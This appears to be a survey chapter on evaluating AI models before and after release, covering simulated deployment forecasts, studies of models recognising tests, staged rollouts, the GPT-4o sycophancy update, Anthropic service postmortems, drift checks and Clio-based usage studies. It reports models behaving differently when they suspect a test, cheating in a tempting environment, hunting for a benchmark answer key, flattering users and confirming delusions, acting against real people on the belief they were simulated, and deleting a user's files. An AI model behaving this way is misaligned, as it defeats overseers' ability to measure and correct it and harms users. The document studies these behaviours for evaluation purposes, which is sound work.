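A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let S be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, T the rate when it answers openings from its own, and R its real rate. Then

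S/R = (S/T) × (T/R)

S/T shows the effect of the change in conversations, and T/R shows the effect of an imperfect simulation. The two can offset each other. If the simulation halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the imperfect simulation. If the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month. Forecasts for later releases will show how much the fix helped.

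Old conversations could still become a bigger problem. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. This suggests using only the most recent conversations, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. All the releases studied were updates to the same product. If a new model could run a user's bank account for the first time, last month's conversations would contain few such requests. The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a user and a new model gradually influence each other. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

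The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success, with calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. The audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the audit could have alerted OpenAI before release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new form would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. This threshold assumes that the audit catches every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that.

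### Public conversations and simulated tools

Outside evaluators usually can't get private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers offered people free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts.

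Predictions from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, predictions for dishonesty and the other misalignment categories were off by an average factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though this difference could be chance. An outside evaluator could use the method to learn roughly how common a problem is, but not to choose between two similar models. The method may also work less well for other companies' models, since the WildChat conversations are all with ChatGPT.

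Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files, websites and other services that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that evaluators want to predict. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model simulated the tools by generating the result of each command or search.

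At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the stand-in the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the sessions apart. But the judge and the stand-in were both GPT-5.4, so the judge might miss the same flaws as the stand-in. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 did give misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. The team also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Comparing that forecast with GPT-5.5's real sessions would be a stronger test.

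### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Needham and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance. Williams and colleagues used a similar method to check whether their simulation looked real. They collected GPT-5.2's replies from real conversations, simulated ones and six groups of ordinary tests, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 which transcripts came from tests.

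The detector labelled 98.9 to 100% of the ordinary test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it usually recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

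A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for mentions of it. Explicit reasoning that it was being evaluated appeared in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0.018% in real use. Reasoning about oversight more generally, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62 to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The simulation's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

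But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the rate at which the model brought up the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who looked only at the second measure would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

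Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's internal activity could reveal what it doesn't say. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning in its reasoning that it might be a test. With no extra instructions, the model added the symbol for 91% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and for none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. When it was told that it was a model that flags tests and that it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94%. The symbol therefore seems to track what the model takes to be a test, and the model recognises exam questions as tests much more readily than it recognises safety tests.

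The researchers then tried three families of methods that read a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. They had trained the model specially for the experiment, so other models may be easier or harder to read. But they consider this one an easy case because it relied on obvious cues.

Newer models make the issue more pressing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model was not necessarily convinced of this, but in very few cases did it clearly take the situation to be real. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people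 monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In this post on the forum LessWrong, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect. A model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or acted recklessly because it assumed nobody real would get hurt. These two effects would call for opposite corrections to its test results.

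### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Recognition distorts a test result only if the model also acts differently. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate b₁ when it thinks it is in a test and b₀ when it does not. It thinks so in a share t of test cases and a share u of real ones. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

test rate − real rate = (t − u)(b₁ − b₀)

For example, if t is 99%, u is 5%, b₁ is 0.5% and b₀ is 2%, the test will show misbehaviour in about 0.5% of cases, while the real rate is about 1.9%. The gap disappears if the model behaves the same either way, however good it is at spotting tests, or if t equals u, which is the aim of deployment simulation. Either training the model to behave consistently or making tests more realistic would therefore close the gap if it worked perfectly.

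Researchers have tried to measure b₁ − b₀ by changing what a model believes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is evidence that a model's belief about being tested affects its behaviour, although suppressing the features may have changed more than that belief. Other results are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open models.

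In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used only one environment.

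Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but giving it correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's objective, perhaps because they were trying to meet the wrong one.

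These two results may be compatible. peralice's line announced a test and hinted at what the test measured, and Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that the hint could matter more than the announcement. If so, counting how often a model's output mentions being tested is a poor way to correct the model's score. Evaluators would do better to record what purpose the model infers for the test, and to run the same cases with different stated purposes.

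A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of capability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and looked for the answer key. A correct answer obtained that way does not show how well the model can research a question.

A model that behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real can be wrong about that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people outside a UK AISI test. In replications, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise evaluators to count bad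 behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### What stress tests are for

Deployment simulation is poorly suited to detecting rare disasters, because even a million replayed conversations may contain none. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. In a product with a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. That might be tolerable for a minor failure, such as an awkward sentence, but not for a severe one, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon.

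Traditional stress tests let evaluators see how a model behaves in a dangerous situation before anyone is at risk. For example, an evaluator can give the model a hundred persistent requests for help with a weapon, or a chance to copy confidential files. The result is weak evidence of how often harmful behaviour will occur in use. But a developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know only that such behaviour can occur and how bad it would be. The prompts should be extreme for this purpose, because nearly all the requests in a representative sample would be harmless.

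A clean result on a stress test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. GPT-5.4 passed every Challenging Prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud. The forecast fitted to those results was 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. The developer had chosen prompts on which older models failed, and a new model may have learned to handle those prompts while still failing on others.

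OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits as separate parts of its work, with deployment simulation alongside the monitoring. Williams and colleagues suggest a way to partly combine simulation with stress testing. Evaluators could replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then give each one less weight when estimating the overall failure rate. This would make rare failures easier to measure if the old conversations contain the situations that trigger them. It would not help with dangers that arise only because the new model can do something its predecessors could not.

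## How is a new version checked while it is being rolled out?

Tests before release miss some failures, so developers often introduce a new version in stages, exposing more people to it each time. They may begin with shadow running, in which the new version answers real requests but users don't see its replies. They may then release it to a small share of users, compare it with the old version in a randomised test, and finally release it to everyone while keeping the ability to switch back to the old version. Developers often skip or merge stages.

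### From hidden replies to full release

In shadow running, the service sends a copy of each request to the new version while the old version answers the user, and the developer compares the two replies. This is similar to forecasting from replayed conversations, but shadow running uses current requests and can use the real servers, so it can also reveal crashes and slow replies. It roughly doubles the computing needed for every request it copies. It can't show how people react to the new replies, because users see only the old version's replies and each conversation continues from those. If the system can book appointments, the developer also has to stop the new version from booking them, or patients will end up with two bookings.

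Engineers call a release to a small share of users a canary release. It lets the developer see complaints, follow-up questions and abandoned conversations, but it can miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be nearly 3 in 10,000.

The results also depend on who gets the new version first. A random share of users resembles the rest, but developers often choose the first users by type of customer. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra only to enterprise customers on its cybersecurity platform, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* (2026). Starting with known customers can limit misuse, but developers learn little from security professionals about how students or patients will use the model.

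At full release, the developer keeps the old version ready so that it can switch users back, which engineers call a rollback. It helps to decide in advance which metric would trigger one, and at what threshold. A rollback can't undo harm that has already happened, such as the loss of a user's files. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox (a barrier that limits what a program can change). The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

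### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test assigns users at random to the old version (A) or the new one (B) and compares a metric between the groups. Suppose 10,000 people use each version of a medical chatbot, and 70% of the first group and 72% of the second rate it as helpful. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/10,000 + 0.72 × 0.28/10,000) ≈ 0.0064

The 95% confidence interval around the 2-point gap therefore runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points. Because the versions were assigned at random, the new version very probably caused the higher ratings.

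Now suppose that the new version also agrees with patients who are wrong about their illness in 6% of conversations, compared with 3% for the old version. The ratings don't measure this, and they may even rise because some patients enjoy being agreed with. Adding more users would only make the developer more confident that people like the new version. Graders could detect the difference with a sample a tenth the size of the one used for the ratings, by checking 1,000 conversations from each group for this fault. They would expect to find a gap of 3 percentage points, with an interval from about 1.2 to 4.8.

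Rare harms require large tests. If a dangerous error affects 1 user in 10,000 with the old version and 2 in 10,000 with the new one, the developer needs roughly 235,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harms that develop slowly require longer tests, because a week of ratings can't show what happens after people have relied on a chatbot for months. Developers also have to plan how often to check the results. A team that checks five times and stops at the first difference that passes the usual 5% significance test has about a 14% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good.

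### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the checks before release in much more detail and acknowledged that some testers had sensed a problem.

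OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

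The update then went through several checks:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests (sets of prompts run without users) | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | The metrics did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off | They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

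OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It tracked problems such as deception mainly to follow overall progress.

The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. If people tend to like flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and judging it by the same ratings makes the change look like an improvement.

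The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of the automated tests and the A/B test override the testers' impressions, which he and OpenAI both call "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong decision, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The company does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and a rule that blocked every slightly odd model might stop many harmless ones. A less drastic response would have been to find out what was bothering the testers, turn it into a criterion and grade replies from both groups in the A/B test against it.

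OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, a day after it began. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The rollout finished before the problem was clear, so a slower one would have exposed fewer people.

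OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models early. It also promised to improve its A/B tests and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

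### When the model is sound but the service is faulty

Answers can also get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the computers and software that ran its Claude models.

| Fault | Began | What happened | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
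| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25–26 August | A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong results | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none.

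Users noticed first, but their complaints in early August were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Anthropic opened an investigation only when the reports became more frequent and persistent late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's server change.

Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releasing changes to small canary groups first, but these checks missed a fault that sent some requests to the wrong server. It says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An average can also hide such a fault. Suppose, using invented success rates, that Claude succeeds at 80% of properly routed requests and 40% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by only 0.32 points, and evaluators would need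 about 250,000 test questions both before and after the change to detect the drop reliably. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about two dozen questions on each.

The third fault was harder to reproduce because it depended on factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers had unknowingly masked the fault with a temporary repair in December 2024, and exposed it when they removed the repair. Anthropic's privacy rules also made examples harder to find, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

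Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of the service. It also committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and added a check for unexpected characters before new code goes live. Going back to an earlier model, as OpenAI did, might not have helped, because the faults were not in the model itself. User feedback was also much more useful here than in OpenAI's A/B test, because people complain about Thai characters in their code but may welcome flattery.

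Outages are easier to catch than bad answers, because software can count failed requests. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update disrupted logins and other functions in ChatGPT and Codex. All affected services had recovered about three hours later, according to OpenAI's incident report (2026).

### Drift

A system's performance can drift after release because its inputs change, the right answers change, or someone alters the system. Each cause calls for a different kind of check. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the challenges in monitoring whether deployed systems still work as intended.

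The pharmacy's dose-drafting system gets 82% of adults' doses right but only 50% of children's. If the hospital opens a children's ward and children's share of prescriptions rises from 5% to 25%, overall accuracy falls from about 80% to 74%, just below the pharmacy's threshold of 75%, even though the system handles each prescription as before. Statisticians call this change in the mix of prescriptions input drift or covariate shift.

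In concept drift, the relation between an input and its correct answer changes. If the hospital revises its dosing manual, a draft that used to be right may now be wrong, even though the prescription and the system haven't changed.

The system's supplier might also update the model, edit the instructions or move the service to different servers without the pharmacy's knowledge.

| Change | Fixed questions, repeated | Comparison of inputs | Newly graded answers |
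|---|---|---|---|
| More children among the patients | No change in score | Detects it | Show the lower overall accuracy |
| Revised dosing manual | No change until someone updates the answer key | No change | Show the new errors |
| Altered model or instructions | Detect it if the questions cover the affected behaviour | No change | Show any loss of accuracy |

With fixed questions, the pharmacy sends the same 200 prescriptions through the live system at regular intervals and compares each answer with the one from the previous run. Suppose 14 answers have gone from right to wrong since the last run and 4 from wrong to right. If the system had not changed, each of those 18 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A pharmacy that ran the test nightly could therefore expect such a split about once a month by chance,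 so it should repeat the run before reporting a problem.

To compare inputs, the pharmacy sorts old and new prescriptions into groups and checks whether the shares have changed. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share)

When the share of children rises from 5% to 25%, the index is about 0.37, and analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. If newborns go from 0.1% of patients to 1%, the index is only about 0.02, which would normally count as stable. But that tenfold rise could be dangerous if the system handles newborns badly, so the pharmacy should track high-risk groups separately. For free text, evaluators can sort requests by topic or train a program to tell last month's requests from this month's. If the program does better than chance, the requests have changed, though not necessarily in a way that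 affects accuracy.

When a new version behaves differently, the cause can be both a change in how people use it and a change in the model itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. After a further rise with GPT-5.4, researchers found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions. If people's choice of personality had been the whole explanation, the word should have become rare once OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. Mentions fell for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting, used the word more than GPT-5.4 did with Nerdy removed. OpenAI traced the pattern to a reward signal for the Nerdy style that favoured creature metaphors, and found that training had spread it to replies in other styles.

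Users sometimes discover changes to a system themselves. In August 2026, a participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* compared the model named in a request with the one named in the server's response, and found that the server had used GPT-5.5 mini instead of GPT-5.6 with extended reasoning, without notice. The user found that normal service had returned on 26 August. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), someone who appears to be OpenAI staff explained in a closing message that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity. Some of these switches may therefore have been deliberate. Either way, anyone who evaluated GPT-5.6 through an affected account would have recorded another model's results as GPT-5.6's.

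### Claude Code in spring 2026

Quality declined again at Anthropic in March and April 2026, this time in the product built around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster replies on most tasks, and Anthropic wrongly assumed that users would prefer the faster replies. It told users about the new default and made the setting easier to change, but most kept the default. After more complaints, it reversed the decision on 7 April.

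The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its choices. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and used tools oddly. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic shipped the change on 26 March and fixed the bug on 10 April.

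The third change was a line in the system prompt that told the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing found no problems, and Anthropic released it on 16 April alongside Claude Opus 4.7. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Evaluators need many questions to detect losses this small. To distinguish 80% from 77% reliably, they need about 2,900 per version if each version gets its own set, and fewer if both answer the same questions.

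None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models directly. An outside evaluator who repeated fixed questions through the API would have seen no decline, even while people using Claude Code got worse results. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. It also promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will gradually roll out any change that might reduce quality, with a "soak period" to observe the change before releasing it further.

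User complaints helped Anthropic find real faults in 2025 and 2026, but a rise in complaints does not always have one large cause. When people said that Codex had become worse around September 2025, OpenAI investigated and found smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no conclusive large fault that would explain a steady decline (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025).

Users can provide stronger evidence by keeping records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she found. Differences between ordinary sessions over time can also reflect changes in the work, since a simple repair needs less research than a new feature. Repeating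 a fixed set of coding tasks in Claude Code would have helped separate changes in the agent from changes in the work.

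## What can be learned from records of real use?

Stella Laurenzo could look for a decline in Claude Code because she had her own session files. Developers hold similar records for most of their users, but there are too many for people to read them all. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Many messages also contain things the sender would not want a stranger to see. Developers therefore have language models do most of the reading, then study the labels, counts and summaries the models produce.

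### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced the tool that Anthropic uses for this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose someone gives Claude their name and town and asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Clio works in five steps:

1. Extract features. A small, cheap model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and places. Here it might write that the user asked whether a painkiller is safe with a blood pressure medicine. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
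2. Group similar conversations. Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means picks k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Describe the groups. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description that set the group apart.
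4. Remove small or identifying groups. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes those that contain private information.
5. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy. A model sorts thousands of small groups under broader headings. The ibuprofen question might end up in a group about drug interactions, under a heading for health advice.

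Analysts can then browse the groups on a map and colour them by language, size or growth. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from October 2024 and found that over 10% were about building web and mobile apps. It also found a network of accounts that were all asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so a grader that judged them one at a time would have passed them all. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts. For safety work like this, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

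To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, and 84% of those in a second set about harmful subjects. Staff also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Clio made mistakes most often on long conversations that covered several topics. These are good results for identifying a conversation's topic, but later studies have used Clio for harder questions.

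### Studies built on Clio

In 2025, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic used Clio to match conversations with tasks from different occupations. Chatterji and colleagues cite this work as showing that 33% of work-related conversations with Claude were about programming.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then used Clio's method to group and describe the worrying ones.

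The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100. In one group, people who believed they were under surveillance kept asking whether they were imagining it, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that they weren't. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development.

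In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems got more approval than average. Users also seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o. The problems became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers point out that the people giving ratings may have changed.

The 0.076% figure rests on 1,100 cases, so its sampling error is only about 6% either way. The screening step misses slightly more than 10% of relevant conversations. Grading errors could matter much more. Opus's grade was within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but that measure counts a "moderate" conversation graded "severe" as a success. The study found several times as many moderate cases as severe ones, so if Opus had graded even a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total.

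In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design studies with the tool for the first time. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Each team wrote its own questions and received grouped results from about 250,000 conversations, but never saw the conversations themselves. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved handing Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford team's early results suggest that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and were more positive when it was warm. Because the study was observational, it can't show whether Claude's behaviour caused people's reactions or the other way round.

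The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. If someone only wanted book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they prefer sitting still. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't offer "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every one. The instructions for naming groups also slightly favour titles that describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic removed one set of answers from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

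The teams tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading groups when applied to conversations with Claude, whose users make fewer casual and creative requests. Anthropic also warns that Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to topics, not to its judgements of a model's behaviour or a user's feelings.

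Group size is also a poor measure of prevalence. Each conversation can belong to only one group, but about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. One topic may be split across several groups because the model worded its summaries differently, and a second run on the same data will produce different groups. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

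### Sorting messages into fixed categories

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used fixed categories throughout.

| | Tamkin and colleagues | Chatterji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 1 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in October 2024 | One message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Left out | Team, Enterprise and API customers | All but consumer plans; users who gave an age under 18, were not logged in or had opted out of model training; deleted conversations; closed or banned accounts |
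| Categories | Thousands of groups found in the data | Lists written in advance, such as 24 topics, or "work" and "not work" |
| Privacy | Summaries without personal details, minimum group sizes and a final check by a model | A model removes personal details before classification, and researchers see only the labels |

GPT-5 mini assigned each message a label from the list. Its input also included up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear by itself. To compare people in different occupations, the researchers used employment records for about 130,000 users, but never saw the individual records. A partner company ran approved calculations on them in a secure system and released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

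Fixed categories make it easier to follow changes over time. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Clio could not track this as easily, because its groups change from run to run. But a use of ChatGPT that nobody had thought of would end up under "other", while Clio might give it its own group.

The labels vary in quality. A commentary with the same title as the study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that the researchers tested their categories on 149 public conversations. Agreement between the human judges, corrected for chance, was 0.46 out of 1 for topic and only 0.13 for whether the user was satisfied with the reply. Chatterji and colleagues found that satisfied users outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than four to one in July 2025, but that ratio is weak evidence because the judges agreed on who was satisfied only slightly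 more often than chance would produce.

Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% for Claude. Part of the gap exists because the Claude figure covers only work-related conversations. But even among work-related ChatGPT messages, all technical help, including mathematics and data analysis, made up just over 10% in July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attract different users.

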